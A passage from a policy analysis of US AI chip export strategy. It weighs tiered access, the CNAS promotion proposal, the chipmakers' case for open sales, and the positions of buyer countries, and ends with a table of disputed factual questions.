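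Their proposal leaves the requirements for promotion open to negotiation. Fixed tiers would be more attractive with published criteria, such as an effective export control law and regular access for American inspectors. A government could then work towards better access without a sovereign wealth fund or personal ties to the White House, and State and Commerce would have fewer separate bargains to negotiate. But a government might pass the required law and never enforce it. Published criteria also leave little room for an unusual opportunity, such as a peace settlement. And a new administration can repeal tiers as easily as it can abandon a deal.

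CNAS favours promoting exports broadly, with safeguards, to crowd out Chinese suppliers while they have little to sell. Leading models would be trained only in the United States and its closest allies, while partners elsewhere would get enough computing power for less advanced work. American companies would also offer useful applications and tools that protect private data, so that fewer governments feel they need their own leading AI cluster.

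Computing for serving customers is hard to keep separate from computing for training models, because the same chips can do both. As training methods improve, a modest cluster can train models that once required a leading one. CNAS also wanted a special partnership with Brazil, but BIS instead put Brazil on its November 2026 list of diversion risks, which suggests how easily export promotion and security can conflict.

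The chip industry prefers open commercial sales, at least outside China and other countries under an arms embargo. Oracle urged Washington to "flood the zone". Supporters argue that every engineer who learns to use Nvidia's software makes its chips more attractive to the next customer, and that foreign revenue pays for research. They also argue that export controls create a protected market for Chinese companies. Hart reports that revenue at the Chinese chip designer Biren rose by nearly 2,000 per cent in a year as Chinese technology companies turned to domestic suppliers.

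But Biren started from very little. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $183.9 million, while Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in a single quarter later that year. Beijing also has its own reasons for wanting a domestic chip industry, and CNAS says one state fund has put close to $100 billion into it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that selling chips openly would let smuggling through third countries continue and leave Washington nothing to bargain with. The chipmakers' case is strongest for close allies and small orders, where little security is at stake.

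### What buyers think

Ereli, writing for the think tank TRENDS in Abu Dhabi, accepts that a country can gain a lot by aligning with the United States, including guaranteed chips and recognition as a trusted partner. But he thinks alignment solves the problem of access by "deepening the structural dependence it was meant to address". The country's future supply then depends on agreeing with whatever Washington's foreign policy becomes.

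He advises middle powers to build data centres for running models, develop models in local languages and invest in chip testing and packaging, rather than try to make everything at home. Countries with cheap energy can also use their data centres to bargain with the United States. The Gulf governments seem to be following much of this advice while buying as many American chips as they can.

Southeast Asian governments have to protect both their data-centre business and their relations with Washington. After the Megaspeed listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he did not want companies to use his country "as a conduit" for getting round American export controls. Malaysia's government has been more resistant to the November 2026 rule and has more to lose if Chinese customers leave.

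Europe's richest countries can buy the chips without a licence, but many Europeans dislike relying on American suppliers. CNAS cites a coalition of European technology companies that called in March 2025 for "radical action" on digital sovereignty, starting with buying local. The EU is paying for public computing centres to reduce its dependence on American cloud companies, but it still relies on American chips. Its most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER, runs on Nvidia's.

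These buyers all want American chips without American control over how they develop AI. Ereli reports that India has budgeted $1.25 billion for a national computing programme. For now, such government spending will still go largely to American companies, but it also pays for engineers and institutions that would make it easier to change suppliers later.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over these policies is about facts that nobody has yet established. The table lists the main questions and how the answers would affect the choice of policy.

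| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will Huawei soon export competitive chips in large numbers? | Open sale or promotion looks better, because refusal loses customers | Washington has more time to demand concessions or to refuse |
| Do many licensed chips end up with forbidden users? | Denial or much stricter tiers | Promotion and negotiated deals are safer |
| Can BIS stop foreign data centres from training leading models? | CNAS's division of work is practical | Denial has a stronger case |
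| Do governments make real concessions that they would otherwise have refused? | Negotiated deals are worth the trouble | Fixed rules or open sale would achieve as much |
| Do the commitments survive a change of president? | Washington can ask for long-term promises | It should ask for things it can get before delivery |

People with the same answers could still choose differently. Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may accept large commercial losses to reduce a small risk of diversion, while someone who mainly fears Chinese economic power may not.

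The US government already has some of the missing evidence. BIS could publish how often it has inspected foreign buyers of AI chips, how many chips it could not account for and how often it then refused further licences. The State Department could tell Congress what each government promised before its companies received chips and what that government has done since. Huawei's exports will become easier to judge during 2027, when its new chips are due to reach customers.
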